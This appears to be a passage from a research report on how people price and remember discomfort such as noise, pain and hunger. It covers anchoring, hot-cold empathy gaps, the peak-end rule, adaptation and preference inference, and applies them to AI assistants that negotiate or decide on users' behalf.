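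Everyone then named prices for listening to 10, 30 and 60 seconds of the noise, three times each, in a random-price auction. The random prices ranged from 5 cents to $1, with low prices more likely, and everyone saw this distribution. After each answer, the computer asked whether the person would also listen for 5 cents less or 5 cents more, and asked them to reconsider if their answers contradicted each other.

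The average price was 40 cents in the group first given a figure of 10 cents, 44 cents in the group given no figure, and 60 cents in the group first given a figure of 50 cents. The difference didn't shrink over the nine rounds, although people kept hearing the noise. The 50-cent group listened to fewer noises than the 10-cent group, 2.8 on average compared with 4.5, and earned $1.53 instead of $2.16.

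The stakes were so small that someone whose true price was 50 cents would have lost only about half a cent per round on average by saying 60 cents. Ariely and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, with 90 students, in which the noises were ten times as long and the payments ten times as large. So that nobody would take the first figure as a hint, they had students turn the first three digits of their social security number into a price (678 became $6.78). Students with numbers in the upper half then wanted $5.76 on average, compared with $3.55 for those in the lower half. Even at these stakes, the same relative error would have cost only about 5 cents a round, so the experiment doesn't show what people would do with a week's wages at stake.

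Other results in the paper show that the prices were far from random. Everyone wanted more for longer noises, and the ratios between a person's prices for 10, 30 and 60 seconds were about the same whichever figure they had seen first. After the second experiment, the students ranked five minutes of the noise among ten other annoyances. On average it came second worst, behind missing a bus by a few seconds and ahead of queuing for half an hour at a favourite restaurant. Although students with high social security numbers had asked for more money, the numbers had no detectable effect on this ranking.

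Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness. On their account, people start with a wide range of acceptable prices, and an irrelevant number can influence which price in that range they choose. They then remember that answer and keep later ones consistent with it. A test with three new noises supported this. One group saw 10, 50 and 90 cents as the starting figures for the three noises, and the other saw them in reverse order. For the third noise, the group that started at 10 cents had just considered 90 cents but still asked for less than the other group, 45 cents compared with 63.

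Competition didn't remove the effect of the starting figure either. In another experiment, groups of six to eight people bid against each other to hear the noise, and the three lowest bidders heard it and were paid the fourth-lowest bid. Bids within each group moved closer together, but groups that had started from 10 cents stayed far apart from groups that had started from $1. The average payment for a noise was 8 cents in the 10-cent groups and 59 cents in the $1 groups. An assistant that tells users what others usually accept might likewise lead them to agree on an arbitrary figure.

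Researchers have disputed how strong the effect is for unpleasant experiences. In *Anchors as Semantic Primes in Value Construction*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2015) described earlier results as inconsistent and ran a new experiment with students in Hangzhou. In each of 90 rounds, a student drew a random number, heard four seconds of noise and named the payment they would want for hearing it again at four times the volume. Students asked for an average of 14.2 yuan after high numbers and 10.6 yuan after low ones. By the researchers' measure, the effect was smaller than in the American experiment but larger than in a later attempt to repeat that experiment. The analysis covered only 19 students. The auction also never drew a price above 15 yuan, so a student asking for 14 had little chance of hearing the louder noise and little reason to name an exact price.

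The Hangzhou results don't fit the idea that only the first number matters. The students had already priced ten noises without seeing any numbers, yet new numbers kept changing their prices. Their brain activity also differed after high and low numbers, both while they waited for the noise and while they listened to it. Ma and colleagues think this means a high number made the noise feel worse, which would be hard to reconcile with the unchanged annoyance rankings at MIT. Brain recordings from 19 people are rather weak evidence for this.

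Arbitrary numbers also affect what people will pay for ordinary products. Ariely and colleagues asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products at a price made from the last two digits of their social security number. The 20% of students with the highest numbers were then willing to pay $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and the 20% with the lowest were willing to pay $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, a later paper by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reports that some people can't even tell whether an experience they have sampled is good or bad.

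### Asking for a price without supplying one

An assistant that asks "Would €5 be enough for an hour's delay?" may get a different price than if it had asked about €15, and both answers may look equally sincere. The user's first answer could then shape every later one. If the user gives the same price a month later, it passes the test of lasting, but it may still be arbitrary, because the user may only be remembering what they said before.

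In the late-dinner case, the delivery service's €10 offer is the first figure. An assistant could ask the user to name a minimum before revealing the offer. In the noise experiment, the group with no first figure gave prices close to those of the low group, but it is impossible to know whether their prices were more accurate. An open question avoids one known source of error, but the user may still answer without much thought.

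Asking users to compare experiences is a better use of their time than asking for prices, since people's rankings stayed the same even when their prices changed. If a user would rather queue for half an hour than go hungry for an hour, and has often paid €8 to skip such a queue, avoiding the hour of hunger is probably worth at least €8 to them. A price the user has paid repeatedly, with real money and in different places, is less likely to depend on one arbitrary number, although the first shop's price may have influenced what they were willing to pay elsewhere.

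The order of questions also matters. In the high-stakes noise experiment, half the students priced the shortest noise first and the other half priced the longest first.

| Order of questions | 100 seconds | 300 seconds | 600 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | $3.78 | $5.56 | $7.15 |
| Longest first | $2.01 | $3.65 | $5.16 |

People asked for nearly twice as much money to hear the 100-second noise when it came first. Each group named a moderate price for the first noise it heard, then adjusted that price up or down for the next. For the same reason, an assistant may get higher prices for both delays if it asks about a 15-minute delay first and an hour-long delay second.

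### More discomfort, only slightly more money

The table also shows that prices can depend only weakly on the amount of discomfort. Students who priced 600 seconds of noise first wanted $5.16, only 37% more than the $3.78 wanted by those who priced 100 seconds first, though the noise lasted six times as long. People distinguished the durations better when they priced several in a row. In the smaller experiment, the average price more than doubled, from 28 cents for 10 seconds to 66 cents for a minute.

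This may be partly reasonable, because even a short noise interrupts whatever a person is doing, and that part of the nuisance doesn't grow with time. But an assistant that multiplied the 10-second price by six would get $1.70 for the minute, more than twice what people wanted. It would make a similar mistake if it scaled up a user's price for a ten-minute wait to an hour.

The strength of a discomfort seems to affect prices more than its length. In Slimani and colleagues' study, prices rose faster than the pain, and people in Zurich asked for three to four times as much for the stronger pain even though each person had felt only one level. The people in Zurich were pricing what they had just felt, whereas the students at MIT mostly priced noises longer or shorter than their sample. This may explain part of the difference, though none of these experiments tested it.

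The response is even weaker when people price conditions they only read about. In *Health utilities and willingness to pay in adult patients with coeliac disease*, Angyal, Lakatos and colleagues (2023) surveyed 312 Hungarian adults with coeliac disease, in which gluten damages the gut. The patients read three descriptions of life with the disease and said what they would pay each month for full health instead. The described patient had almost no symptoms on a strict gluten-free diet, but had frequent bloating and stomach pain and was regularly tired without one.

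The patients rated these two conditions 85 and 37 on a line where 100 is the best health imaginable. The second rating is more than four times as far below 100 as the first, but the average stated payment only roughly doubled, from €648 to €1,251 a year. The list of monthly sums stopped at about €277, which may have limited some answers, since 17% of patients chose the maximum for the worst condition. Nobody actually had to pay, so the answers may also be affected by hypothetical bias.

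Even so, many patients who would not give up any of their life for better health would pay for it. When asked about their own current health, 60% of the patients would give up no time, whereas only about 21% would pay nothing. The amounts varied widely. A quarter would pay no more than about €66 a year to be free of their symptoms, and another quarter would pay €997 or more.

### The same hunger at different incomes

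Payments vary partly because some people have more money than others. The average payment in the Hungarian survey, €845 a year for the patients' current health, was about one month's net household income per head. For someone with half that income, the same payment would be two months' income.

Economists usually assume that an extra euro matters less to people who have more of them. *New findings from the time trade-off for income approach* uses a formula of this kind, and one version of it measures the value of income by its logarithm. A small sum p then takes away about p/Y from someone with income Y. If an hour of hunger costs a person d on the same scale, the sum that balances it is:

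p ≈ d × Y

Two users may mind the hour equally, with d at 0.004. The one who lives on €1,000 a month would accept €4 for it, and the one who lives on €4,000 would want €16. Each price is right for that user. If the offer for the late dinner is €10, the first user's assistant should accept it and the second's should refuse.

Comparing prices across users can mislead, because a richer user can pay more to avoid the same discomfort. Suppose a clinic gives its one early appointment to the patient whose assistant bids most. A richer user with a mild ache bids €40, and a poorer user in severe pain bids €15. The richer user gets the appointment, although the poorer user would gain far more from it. A shared household assistant would make the same mistake if it always spared the person who would pay more to avoid discomfort. It would need to use ratings or direct comparisons of the discomforts instead.

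Laboratory experiments provide little evidence that people with higher incomes ask for more money to bear discomfort. In Zurich, they asked for slightly less in the shock experiment, the opposite of what the formula implies, and income made no clear difference in the other two experiments. Most participants were students and many reported no income, so these results are weak evidence of how prices differ between a cleaner and a surgeon. Vlaev and colleagues found that the cash people had just received for the experiment affected their prices. A user's price may therefore change on payday even if their yearly income doesn't.

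### Tiredness and hunger

None of these experiments paid people to be tired or to go without food. In the closest one, *Forced choices reveal a trade-off between cognitive effort and physical pain*, Vogel, Savelson and colleagues had people choose between a demanding mental task and real heat on the skin. People generally avoided the most demanding tasks, and some chose pain to avoid hard thinking. By varying the heat and the difficulty, the researchers could work out how much pain people would accept to avoid a given amount of effort.

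The method suits an assistant because it compares two discomforts directly, without income or unrelated prices affecting the answer. The user with the painkiller faces a similar choice between a sore afternoon and one in which work takes more effort. But people can stop making an effort, while drowsiness from a tablet lasts until the drug wears off. Physical exhaustion may differ from both. For hunger, laboratory studies provide only general lessons about how people set prices, and no price for an assistant to start from.

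### Bidding to spare someone else

An assistant sets a price on somebody else's discomfort, and people do this too. In *The effect of uncertainty on pain decisions for self and others*, Loued-Khenissi, Martin-Brevet and colleagues (2022) compared how people decide about pain for themselves and for others. They tested 63 pairs in Geneva, 20 of them couples and 43 strangers. One member of each pair made all the decisions, and the other sat nearby without communicating. The decider received the pain, a laser pulse on the hand, in one block of ten rounds, and the partner or stranger received it in the other block.

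At the start of each round, the decider saw how strong the pain would be and how likely it was. They chose between making the pain one level milder for certain and having a 50% chance of avoiding it. They then bid up to 2 francs for the relief they had chosen. If the bid reached a hidden, randomly drawn price, they got the relief and paid their bid.

On average, deciders bid 0.81 francs to spare themselves, 0.93 to spare a partner and 0.95 to spare a stranger. The researchers assigned the roles at random, so the recipients would presumably also have bid about 0.81 for themselves. If so, the deciders bid 15% to 18% more for other people's relief than those people would have bid.

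The bids are an imperfect measure of willingness to pay, because winners paid what they bid and so had a reason to bid low. In the auction described earlier, the draw sets the winner's price. Here, someone who cared only about their own money and comfort would do best to bid half of what the relief was worth to them. Deciders may have valued other people's relief more highly than their own, or they may have been less inclined to bid low when somebody else would feel the result. The other person was also sitting next to them, and the researchers had provided the money.

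The deciders were also more cautious with strangers, choosing the certain, partial relief more often for them than for themselves. Their choices for romantic partners didn't clearly differ from their choices for themselves. Whether this caution helped depends on how much worse strong pain is than mild pain. The researchers had set the three pain levels at about 3, 5 and 7 out of 10. If the badness of pain rises with its square, as Slimani and colleagues' prices suggest, a certain reduction from 7 to 5 is about as good as halving the chance of a 7. For a pain of 5, the certain reduction to 3 is better than halving the chance. Even so, a person who would rather gamble on complete relief might feel overprotected.

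Deciders generally rated other people's pain higher than their own. When the outcome had been more uncertain, they rated a stranger's pain lower, but not their partner's or their own. The ratings aren't fully comparable, because deciders could feel their own pain but judged other people's only from pictures on a screen.

In these results, the main risk of deciding for someone else is spending too much to protect them. The deciders bid money they could have kept, but an assistant spends the user's money, so the user pays for its caution. If the user would take €12 for the late dinner and the assistant adds 18%, it will hold out for about €14 and turn down an offer of €13 that the user would have welcomed.

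The same applies when a relative or carer sets the minimum for a user who can't easily do it. One experiment with small sums and mostly young adults doesn't justify reducing every carer's figure by 15%. An assistant could instead ask which trade-offs the user has accepted before, and give those answers more weight than the carer's opinion of what the user should be spared.

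## What people report and choose while they are in discomfort

Someone who decides just after lunch how much they would need to be paid to eat dinner late isn't hungry when they decide. Most surveys have the same weakness, because they ask people about discomfort they aren't feeling. An assistant could instead ask the user during the discomfort, or look at what they choose then. The user's answers often differ from what they said beforehand, and the assistant has to decide which to act on.

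### Wishes before, during and after labour

In *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values*, Christensen-Szalanski (1984) asked women how much they wanted to avoid anaesthesia while giving birth. He asked them about a month before the birth, at several stages of labour and a month afterwards. Before the birth and in early labour, they generally wanted to avoid anaesthesia. In active labour, their preferences moved sharply towards avoiding pain. A month after the birth, their preferences had moved back towards avoiding anaesthesia.

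Christensen-Szalanski explained the reversal by discounting, in which the pain counted for more once it was close. The economist George Loewenstein disagreed in *Out of Control* (1996), pointing out that discounting should have changed the women's minds shortly before the pain began, but they changed their minds only once they were feeling it. On his account, people in a comfortable or "cold" state underestimate how strongly pain, hunger or fatigue will affect what they want, while people in a "hot" state wrongly expect to go on wanting what they want now. These two errors make up the hot-cold gap.

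The women were comfortable both a month before the birth and a month after it. Their answers at those two times may agree because both times they failed to appreciate what labour was like. Their return to their earlier view therefore doesn't show that they were mistaken during labour.

Loewenstein later applied the idea to medicine. *Living life in the hot and cold state part 2 medical implications*, in Medical Economics, explains that patients may choose a treatment while feeling fear, anxiety or pain that may not last. The gap also affects judgements about other people. According to the encyclopedia article *Hot-cold empathy gap*, thirsty people tend to assume that others are thirsty too, so a comfortable nurse or relative may well underestimate a patient's pain. The people in Geneva bid more for others' relief than for their own, but they took the same laser pulses themselves in other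 rounds, so their bids don't contradict this.

### Snacks chosen a week ahead

The labour study shows that wishes change, but not how much of the change people foresee. To measure this, Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, asked 200 employees at workplaces in Amsterdam to choose a free apple, banana, or less healthy snack, such as a chocolate bar or crisps, to receive the following week. Half chose just after lunch, when most people are satisfied, and half in the late afternoon, when most are hungry. Within each half, some expected their snack after lunch and others in the late afternoon. A week later the researchers came back and let everyone choose again.

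The table shows the share who picked an unhealthy snack. The last column is calculated from the numbers who changed their minds.

| Hunger when choosing ahead | Hunger when eating | Chosen a week ahead | Chosen on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Satisfied | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Satisfied | 44% | 82% |
| Satisfied | Satisfied | 26% | 70% |

People took their future hunger into account when choosing snacks, but their hunger at the time of choosing also influenced them, even though it was irrelevant. It raised the share of unhealthy snacks by 18 to 22 percentage points. When people who weren't hungry chose for an afternoon when they would be, 56% of their choices were unhealthy. The share would have been about 26% if they had ignored their future hunger and about 78% if they had foreseen it fully, so they made a little over half of the full adjustment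 (30 of 52 points).

If people make the same error when they name prices, it could easily change the decision about the late dinner. Suppose the user would want €2 to go an extra hour without food when they are full and €12 when they are hungry. If the assistant asked after lunch what they would want when hungry, they would allow for a little over half of the €10 difference and say about €8. The assistant would then accept the €10 offer, which the user would have refused at nine in the evening.

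The hot-cold gap can't explain everything in the table. Among people who were satisfied on both occasions, the share of unhealthy snacks still rose from 26% to 70%. Read and van Leeuwen explain this by the extra weight people give to anything immediate. In their example, a healthy choice yields 25 units of benefit at first and 200 later, and an unhealthy one yields 100 at each time. Someone who counts everything that isn't immediate at half its value compares them like this:

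- On the day: healthy 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125, unhealthy 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150
- In advance: healthy 0.5 × 225 = 112.5, unhealthy 0.5 × 200 = 100

Almost everyone who changed their choice had planned to eat a healthy snack, such as an apple, and then took an unhealthy one, such as chocolate. Between 62% and 82% of those who had chosen a healthy snack switched, compared with at most 8% of those who had chosen an unhealthy one. People who were hungry when they chose and would be hungry again when they ate already knew what that hunger felt like. Read and van Leeuwen think these people were trying to impose self-control on their future selves rather than mispredicting what they would want, like smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette.

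The experiment is limited as evidence about discomfort because the researchers inferred hunger from the time of day instead of measuring it. People are also often more tired in the late afternoon, which may have affected their choices. And choosing between crisps and a banana doesn't show how much someone minds going without food.

### Later evidence on pain, craving and hunger

Read and Loewenstein (1999) asked people how much money they would want for enduring the pain of holding a hand in ice-cold water. Some had sampled the pain just before answering, some a week earlier, and some never. Read and van Leeuwen, citing this experiment, say that those who had never felt the pain greatly underestimated it. The Decision Lab's *The Empathy Gap* reports that those who had just felt it asked for the most money. A user may therefore name a lower price for a headache a week after the last one than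 on the same day.

Craving has a similar effect. The BehavioralEconomics.com entry *Hot-cold empathy gap* describes a 2008 study in which smokers who were not craving a cigarette underestimated how much they would value smoking at a later session. For the same reason, hypothetical questions may understate how much people want to avoid discomfort, since Kang and Camerer, in *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*, found that people paid more to avoid unpleasant outcomes when the choice was real.

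Hunger can also affect decisions unrelated to the next meal. In an experiment at the University of Dundee, people chose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, either after fasting for ten hours or within two hours of eating. The Psychonomic Society's *You are not yourself when you're hungry* describes a typical choice between five chocolate bars now and ten in four hours. Neuroscience News' *Don't make major decisions on an empty stomach* reports that people would normally wait 35 days for a reward to double, but only three days when hungry. Results for money seem less consistent than results for food. Still, an assistant should probably avoid asking users just before dinner how long they would wait for a better appointment.

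Loewenstein lists fatigue among the states that distort predictions, but the experiments above tested only pain, craving and hunger. A reasonable guess from their results is that someone who feels rested on Sunday might agree too readily to a two-hour bus journey on Thursday evening. An assistant could check this by asking the same user again when they are tired.

### Pain as people feel it and as they remember it

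Asking afterwards is also a problem, because people don't remember every minute equally. In *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003), 682 patients at a Toronto hospital rated their pain from 0 to 10 once a minute during an examination of the bowel. For half of them, chosen at random, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes at the end. This was uncomfortable, but much less painful than what came before.

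Patients who had the extended procedure reported less pain in the final minutes, averaging 1.7 compared with 2.5 in the other group. Afterwards they rated the discomfort of the whole procedure 4.4, compared with 4.9, and ranked it as less unpleasant in a list of experiences that included a visit to the dentist. The worst pain was about the same in both groups, and so was total pain. Multiplying average pain by duration gives about 97 points for the extended procedure and 99 for the usual one. The trial shows that a gentler ending makes people remember the procedure as less unpleasant, but it is a weak test of whether they prefer more pain in total, because the extended procedure lasted less than a minute longer on average.

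The length of the procedure hardly affected how patients remembered it. Duration had a correlation of 0.10 with remembered discomfort, compared with 0.44 for the worst moment and 0.33 for the last three minutes. Psychologists call this pattern the peak-end rule. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues pooled earlier studies in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (2022) and found that the peak and end had a large effect, stronger than that of duration. Among the Toronto patients, however, average pain had the highest correlation with remembered discomfort, 0.56. Their memories were therefore a much better guide to how strong the pain had generally been than to how long it had lasted.

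This can reverse the ranking of two options. Suppose a user can have either of two procedures, and will remember each as being as bad as the average of the discomfort at its worst moment and at its last.

| | Pain, minute by minute | Total felt | Worst | Last | Remembered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure A | 5 minutes at 5, then 5 at 8 | 65 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Procedure B | the same, then 10 minutes at 3 | 95 | 8 | 3 | 5.5 |

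Procedure B involves all the pain of procedure A plus ten more painful minutes, yet a user who had been through both would remember B as milder and might ask for it again. Daily Philosophy's *The Memories of Our Experiences* summarises Daniel Kahneman's distinction between the experiencing self, which suffers, and the remembering self, which makes the decisions.

Patients' memories of a colonoscopy predicted whether they came back for another over the following years, but none of the minute-by-minute measures of pain significantly did. Of those who had ranked it as the worst experience on the list, 45% returned, compared with 64% of those who had ranked it as the mildest. The gentler ending itself made little difference. Of the patients who had it, 53% returned, compared with 48% of those who didn't, and the effect was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for medical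 history and findings. Even so, when a user avoids something painful, the assistant may be seeing the effect of a memory rather than of the pain.

Even when people misremember how much discomfort they felt, the memory can affect their later choices. A better ending may be worth a few extra uncomfortable minutes if it makes someone more willing to return for cancer screening. The argument for the shorter procedure is much stronger if the user will never need another one.

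### How patients adapt

Healthy people can overestimate how bad illness would feel, even though they can underestimate acute pain. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) compared 49 people with kidney failure with 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. The patients had dialysis three times a week for about three hours each time. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer and rated their mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant) when it beeped.

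The patients' average mood was 0.70 and the healthy group's was 0.83, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the healthy people imagined being on dialysis, they expected an average mood of −0.38, so they thought they would be unhappy most of the time. The patients also misjudged the effect of their illness, believing that their mood would be 1.16 if they had never had kidney disease, well above the 0.83 that the healthy people reported.

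Riis and colleagues conclude that the patients had largely adapted. They doubt that patients use the scale differently, with "very pleasant" meaning less to someone who is ill, but they could not rule it out. Only about a third of the patients they approached agreed to take part, but those who declined described their typical mood much as the participants did.

The result is limited evidence about pain and tiredness because the patients did not report significantly more of either than the healthy group. On a scale from 0 to 6, average pain was 1.4 for the patients and 1.1 for the healthy group, and average tiredness was 2.1 for both. The study therefore doesn't show that people who are often in pain stop minding it. Cheerful people can also still value relief, because they can care about what an illness prevents them from doing. For a user with long-term back pain, an assistant should distrust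 a default based on healthy people's forecasts, but it has no reason to assume that the user would pay less for a heat patch.

### Ratings by phone and readings from a wearable

Riis and colleagues used a method called ecological momentary assessment, or experience sampling. Their handheld computers prompted people at random times and asked how they felt at that moment, which a phone can now do. In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues attribute part of the method's popularity to its directness, as single ratings given afterwards are thought to be biased. Random timing matters because an assistant that asked about pain only when the user complained would record only bad moments.

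People are fairly willing to answer. The patients responded to 72% of the prompts and the healthy group to 78%, which was about 40 responses per person in a week. Each prompt brought about a dozen questions, but participants were paid at least $30, and the researchers dropped anyone who answered fewer than 40% of the prompts. A user who only wants help with appointments will tolerate much less, so one question a few times a week would be more realistic, preferably close to a decision that depends on the answer.

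Momentary ratings suit short and mild discomforts, but like other pain ratings, they don't show how much avoiding the discomfort is worth to the user. To learn that, the assistant needs to pair ratings with choices. For example, a user might pay €12 for a taxi when they rate their pain at 6, but take the bus when they rate it at 3. After a few such pairs, the assistant could ask for a rating before the next journey and have a reasonable idea of whether to suggest the taxi or the bus.

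A wearable requires no effort from the user, but it measures their body rather than how they feel. It can record movement, heart rate and roughly how long someone slept. Pain may raise the heart rate, but so may climbing stairs, drinking coffee or arguing. A short night makes tiredness likely but doesn't show how tired the person feels. A sensor can also measure blood glucose, but the Dundee researchers did that and still had to ask people how hungry they were.

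Readings like these are most useful for deciding when to ask. If a user who usually walks 6,000 steps by evening has walked only 800, the assistant could ask whether their back is worse before booking a clinic across town. The low count might also mean they spent the day reading.

### Choices about pain relief

Real choices made in pain don't require people to predict or remember how pain feels. After surgery, patients can often give themselves painkillers by pressing a button on a pump. Each press releases a set dose into a vein, and the pump then won't release another for a few minutes, to prevent an overdose. More relief can mean more nausea and drowsiness, so each dose a patient requests looks like a small trade-off made while in pain.

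The number of presses is still hard to interpret. Someone who presses rarely may have little pain, dislike feeling drowsy, fear addiction or have slept through the afternoon. Frequent presses may come from a patient in severe pain, or from one who is anxious and finds the button reassuring. Presses that don't trigger a dose bring no relief, but they may indicate that the patient wanted some.

An experiment at University College London avoided most of these complications. Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2015), in *Anticipation and Choice Heuristics in the Dynamic Consumption of Pain Relief*, gave people 2,400 imaginary milligrams of pain relief to spend over 60 rounds of electric shocks. Without relief, a round had 14 shocks on average, at a strength each person had rated about 6 out of 10. Every 10 milligrams removed one shock on average. People could use at most 120 milligrams in a round, which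 left an average of two shocks.

Anyone who used the whole supply would expect 600 shocks, no matter when they used it. They could take ten in every round, or 14 in each of the first 40 rounds and two in each of the last 20. The choices therefore show how people want to distribute pain over time, not how much they would give up to reduce it.

The analysis covers 30 of the 35 people tested. Most saved relief for the end, spread it evenly or switched between the two. Nobody consistently used close to the maximum relief at the start, which is what people would do if they simply cared less about later pain.

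Earlier the same day, these 30 people had made one-off choices between shocks sooner and shocks later. Many preferred to get the pain over with, which the researchers take as a sign of dread. This preference correlated only weakly with saving relief for later (at most about 0.2, not statistically significant), although dread should lead to both, since saving relief leaves less pain ahead. With only 30 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest link. A model based on each person's one-off choices explained just 3% to 7% of the variation in how they spent their relief.

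A model that combined three simple rules, "save now, spend later", "spread it evenly" and "spend now, suffer later", described the behaviour much better. It explained 56% of the variation, and a refined version explained 80%. Story and colleagues devised the rules after seeing the data, so these figures overstate how well the rules would predict a new person's choices. People also favoured round numbers. The screen showed the average amount left per round, which may have encouraged people to spread their relief evenly. Some may also have kept to that amount at first out of habit or caution, until they trusted the set-up.

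People may have other reasons for saving relief, such as enjoying an improvement, keeping a reserve in case the pain gets worse, or avoiding a decline after a good spell. Story and colleagues acknowledge that their rules can produce the same behaviour as careful planning under several different sets of preferences. An assistant would have the same difficulty interpreting a user who has ten tablets left and takes none on Monday. The user may not mind Monday's pain, or may mind it a great deal but fear running out by Friday.

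### The same behaviour, many explanations

It would be natural to hope that more observation would settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it can't do so by itself. They describe a person by a reward function R, which says how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's habits, biases and mistakes. What an observer sees is the resulting behaviour, or policy, π:

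p(R) = π

The observer knows π and wants to find R. But for any R whatsoever, some planner produces exactly the observed behaviour. Suppose a user takes a tablet whenever their pain reaches 6. Here are three explanations that fit perfectly:

- The user values relief above alertness at that level of pain, and chooses what they value most.
- The user values nothing, and takes tablets at 6 by pure habit.
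- The user hates taking tablets at 6, and always chooses what they value least.

All three predict the same behaviour on every future day, so no further observation can tell them apart. The problem remains even when Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who can already predict everything the person will do.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour, as scientists usually do when several fit, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. A realistic account of a person has to list both what they want and the many ways they go wrong. An account based on pure habit only has to describe the behaviour, so it is at least as simple. Reversing both the person's values and the planner that turns those values into choices adds almost nothing to the program's length,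 so a user who always chooses the worst option is about as simple to describe as one who always chooses the best. The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, and there is no agreed definition of one.

No sensible person would believe the third explanation. People largely agree about who is acting irrationally, which suggests that they share assumptions about what humans want and how they fail. Armstrong and Mindermann claim that such assumptions have to come from outside the observed behaviour. In practice, cases are difficult when two explanations are both plausible. A user who never takes a tablet may value a clear head, or may wrongly believe that a single tablet is addictive. The assistant should respect the preference but correct the belief, and its records look the same in both cases.

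Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a related result for people who learn from experience but misperceive it. Suppose a heat patch works on a share μ of days. The user notices a success with probability u and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. To them, the patch seems to work on this share of days:

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

If a patch works half the time, and the user notices every success but mistakes 40% of failures for successes, then the share of uses that seem to work, ν, is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.7. In the model, this user makes choices in the same pattern as one who judges every outcome correctly and whose patch really works 70% of the time. An assistant that sees only purchases can't tell the two users apart, however many it sees.

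Biechy and colleagues show that an observer who intervenes can sometimes do better. If people overlook failures more readily the more they believe in something, the observer can make it fail several times in a row. A clear-sighted user will then give up, while a biased one will carry on. The test may not work for a bias of constant strength, like the one in the example. It would also mean secretly giving a user in pain a heat patch that doesn't work, which no assistant should do. Asking the user to rate their pain before and after each patch is better, because it gives some evidence about the outcome as well as the choice.

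Other proposals also bring in outside information. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests experiments that change people's circumstances and record how their behaviour responds. These could identify preferences, but only if researchers already assume something about how people turn preferences into choices. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes observing people on tasks where their goals are known, to learn how their goals relate to their behaviour. An assistant could do an everyday version of this by asking about a few past choices, such as "Did you skip the tablet because you wanted to stay alert?" This assumes that users understand their own reasons, which is often but not always true.

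### Whether to follow the earlier or the present wish

Even if the assistant solves all these problems and works out exactly what the user wanted on Sunday and what they want now, in pain, on Thursday, it still has to choose which of the two to follow.

One argument for following the earlier wish is that the user had time to think and could consider the whole week instead of the next ten minutes. Some people also plan because they expect to change their minds. Read and van Leeuwen mention Ulysses, who knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens and had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear them safely. Ignoring such a plan as soon as the wish changes would defeat its purpose.

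The argument for following a person's wishes while they are in pain is that they have to bear the pain and now know what it feels like, which they could only imagine when they made their plan. In the snack experiment, people who were not hungry foresaw little more than half the effect of their future hunger. A woman who planned to give birth without anaesthesia may not have known what she was agreeing to. If she asks for pain relief during labour and is able to decide, her doctors should not hold her to the plan.

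The conflict is sharper with advance directives, which are instructions about medical treatment for a time when the person can no longer decide. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed a woman with dementia who seems content but who, when well, had asked not to be treated in that condition. He argued that her earlier instruction should prevail because it expressed her view of what made her whole life good, and she could no longer form such a view. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that people write these instructions with little idea of what the illness will be like, and that the current patient has interests of her own.

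The evidence on adaptation supports part of Dresser's objection. Healthy people expected to be miserable on dialysis, while the patients were mostly in a good mood, so an instruction to refuse dialysis could rest on a wrong prediction. The evidence doesn't refute Dworkin, since someone may refuse a treatment for reasons unrelated to mood. An instruction written in the days after a frightening diagnosis may instead reflect a fear that would have passed.

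An assistant's users can usually still make their own decisions, and when they ask for relief from something they are feeling now, it should generally follow that wish over an earlier one. Refusing would be certain to leave them in discomfort, to protect a plan that may have been based on a poor forecast. The earlier wish deserves more weight when the user foresaw the change, asked for help in resisting it, and would be worse off later for giving in. If someone has asked the assistant to discourage late takeaways and tries to order one at nine in the evening, it can remind them of that request and perhaps suggest waiting ten minutes. If they still want the food, it should place the order.

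When the user makes a plan, the assistant can find out which kind it is by asking, "If you feel differently once it hurts, should I remind you of this or just go along with you?" The user will also be comfortable when answering, so the best time to ask is soon after they have felt that pain.

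## AI systems that ask, infer and act on the answer

After picking a good moment to ask, an assistant still has to choose a useful question, turn the answer into an exchange rate, and use that rate to change what it does. A system can do one of these steps well and another badly, so each needs its own evidence.

*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) treats the use of AI agents to buy things for users as a principal-agent problem, the economists' term for the difficulties that arise when one party acts for another without fully knowing what the other wants. The agent never observes the user's preferences directly, so it has to infer them from evidence such as the prompt, earlier conversations, past behaviour and facts like age or income. Asking questions is the only way it can get better evidence on demand.

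### How a language model picks its next question

Preference-learning software has traditionally calculated which questions to ask. Two common aims are to reduce uncertainty about the user's preferences and to reduce the largest loss a wrong decision could cause (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026, *Agentic-Priors*).

Suppose the hungry user's price for an hour's delay is between €4 and €20, and the offer is €10. The user could lose up to €6 if the assistant refuses and up to €10 if it accepts. Before deciding, the assistant asks whether the user would wait for €12. If they say yes, accepting the €10 can cost them at most €2, and if they say no, refusing costs them nothing. This reduces the largest possible loss from €6 to €2. Asking about €18 would be much less useful, because after a yes the largest possible loss would still be €6.

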